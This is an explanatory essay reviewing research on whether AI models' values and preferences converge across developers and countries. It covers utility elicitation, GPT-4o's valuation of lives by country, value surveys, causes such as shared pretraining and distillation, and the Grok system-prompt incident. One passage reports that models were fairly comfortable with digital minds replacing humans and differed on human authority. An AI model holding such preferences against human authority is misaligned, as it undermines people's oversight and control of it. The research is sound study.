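In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then estimated each event's utility to each model, meaning how much the model valued it.

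They assumed that a model's utility for an event varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses event x over event y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as the gap between them grows.

The researchers then compared the utilities of every pair of models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had more similar utilities, and this held across developers.

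Part of this trend could come from weaker models answering less consistently. Suppose every model had the same underlying preferences, but random error made up half of the variation in small models' estimated utilities and a tenth in large models'. Two small models' utilities would then have a correlation of 0.5, and two large models' a correlation of 0.9. Smaller models did answer less consistently in this study, more often preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time. The study also compared models by capability rather than by date, so it does not show that models converge over time.

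The best-known result concerns the value of lives in different countries. The researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country to a ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. One Japanese life is then worth N American lives when

a(US) × ln(N) + b(US) = b(Japan).

For GPT-4o, N was about 10. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, so it did not favour its developer's country.

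The ratio depends heavily on the wording. The original prompt had the model choose between two states of the world, without saying that the people in the option it rejected would die. A reader of the paper informally reran the test and got a ratio of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording, and 1.7 after making the deaths explicit. One of the researchers replied that the ratios also moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. GPT-4o may therefore have a weak tendency to rank countries in this order, but the ten-to-one ratio is not a reliable guide to how it would act.

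More recent work confirms that individual models have consistent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models, six of them Chinese, and reports that a single ranking for each model correctly predicted 94.4% of its choices on average, and 93.6% even for the small Qwen3.5-9B. The rankings could still differ from model to model. The study also found a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour.

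### Evidence from newer models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values, including stimulation (seeking novelty), self-direction (independence) and universalism. The models formed a narrow group at the edge of the human range. Most models differed more from the people of the most similar country than the people of any two countries differed from each other. Models from different developers therefore resemble one another partly because they all differ from people.

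Within that group, the models still had different priorities:

| Model | Developer's country | Top three values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | China | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Doubao 1.5 | China | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
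| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |

DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 share two of their top three values, while Gemini and Claude share none. The developer's country doesn't explain this pattern.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) also found that models keep some differences in values. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, in nine runs each. The researchers used a keyword search to list the kinds of value mentioned in each final prompt. For each pair of prompts, they then divided the number of kinds found in both by the number found in either. This overlap averaged 0.587 for prompts from the same model and 0.476 for prompts from different models. The gap is statistically clear but modest, and the search probably counted some values that the prompts mentioned but did not endorse.

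*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found in a small exploratory test that models had surprisingly similar preferences about the long-term future of AI. For example, they were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans. They disagreed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out.

The *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *Utility Engineering*, compares newer models. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 choose between pairs of people, companies and countries. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the dashboard, turns off the models' extended reasoning and leaves out refusals. Both steps could make a model's preferences look stronger than they are in ordinary use.

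There is much less evidence about change over time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that later and larger Qwen models cluster more tightly, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of size, and it covers only one developer. A better test would be to ask several generations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models the same questions. Researchers could do this now, because the weights of many old models are still available to download.

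### Possible causes

Developers everywhere train their models on overlapping, English-heavy web text. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes the models' preferences converge, but they did not test this.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran a similar test with metaphors. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five subjects they tested. The model still strongly favoured one comparison for four of the five subjects, so it had probably learned those preferences in pretraining. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and most often compared time to a river. They had to repeat an unusual comparison five to seven times before the model learned it.

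This is good evidence that pretraining can produce repetitive answers, but values may be easier to change than metaphors. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning quickly shifted small models' stances on immigration. Models pretrained on much of the same text may therefore start with similar values that later training can still change.

Most developers use similar post-training to make their assistants helpful, honest and harmless. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, rather than because Democrats support it. They also cite research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. They cannot tell from their own data which explanation is right.

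Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow range of values to this kind of training. They found that models with private weights form tighter groups than open-weight ones, which fits their explanation. But the private models also tend to be larger, so size could be the reason. Ceron and colleagues found that most of their models' answers already matched the training text before post-training, which suggests that post-training isn't the only cause.

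If Chinese developers train on text written by ChatGPT or Claude, their models could pick up American values. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic text as a possible cause of the similarity they found between models. OpenAI's models were unusually similar to other companies' models, which would be expected if many developers had trained on OpenAI's outputs. But Alibaba's commercial models were too, so the pattern doesn't show which developers trained on whose outputs.

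The distillation experiments by Naseh and colleagues and by CTGT suggest that a political stance passes to another model mainly when the training outputs include political answers. The effect of American outputs on Chinese models' values therefore probably depends on whether those outputs include political or moral advice. This explanation for convergence is the least tested, but researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of the same base model, one with such outputs and one without.

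### Pressures to differ

China's approval tests make Chinese and American models differ more on politics, but may make them more alike on discrimination. The tests cover it, and American developers also train their models to avoid it. American purchasing rules could make American models more like one another, since every company that sells to federal agencies has to meet the same neutrality standard.

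National programmes can give models a distinct character, as the Swiss developers of Apertus tried to do with their charter. But the Apertus developers and Yandex both relied on Qwen. A country that reuses foreign models may change their answers on a few important subjects and keep the original answers on the rest.

Companies may also want their models to stand out. Elon Musk has promoted xAI's Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considers too "woke". In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The incident shows that a company, or one employee, can quickly change a chatbot's political behaviour without retraining the model.

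Grok is marketed as politically different, but tests give mixed results on how much it differs from other models. Grok and Gemini differed most among the American models that Buyl and colleagues tested, and Ozerov found Grok 4.7 the least pro-China of 25 models. An informal test using the *Utility Engineering* method found that Grok 4 Fast, unlike the other models, gave roughly equal weight to the lives of people of different races and sexes. DeepSeek V3.1 closely resembled GPT-5 and Gemini on race. But an earlier version of Grok rated world leaders much as GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral did.

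Models from the same company can differ in values too. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between versions, for instance in the balance of emotional warmth and rigour. Anthropic notes that character training and other fine-tuning choices differ slightly from version to version. If such choices can make one developer's models differ, they could also do so for models from different developers that share most of their training text.

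### Can convergence and political divergence both hold?

*IssueBench* found that models from different developers responded almost identically to the same kinds of request on most issues, but that Qwen differed clearly on Chinese politics. Both results come from the same test, so a difference in method cannot explain the contrast. However, the test included only one Chinese developer, and the models tested date from 2024.

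The boundary between the two kinds of topic is not sharp. Gemini and Grok differ on equality and national sovereignty, which have nothing to do with China, and some Chinese and American models are close together in the middle of Ozerov's ranking on Chinese politics. But models are most often similar on personal morality and many social issues, where developers train on similar text and have similar aims. They differ most often where a government demands a particular answer or a company has a reason to offer one. The same models will therefore appear to converge on a test made up mostly of questions about divorce and carbon emissions, and to diverge on one about Taiwan and Xinjiang.
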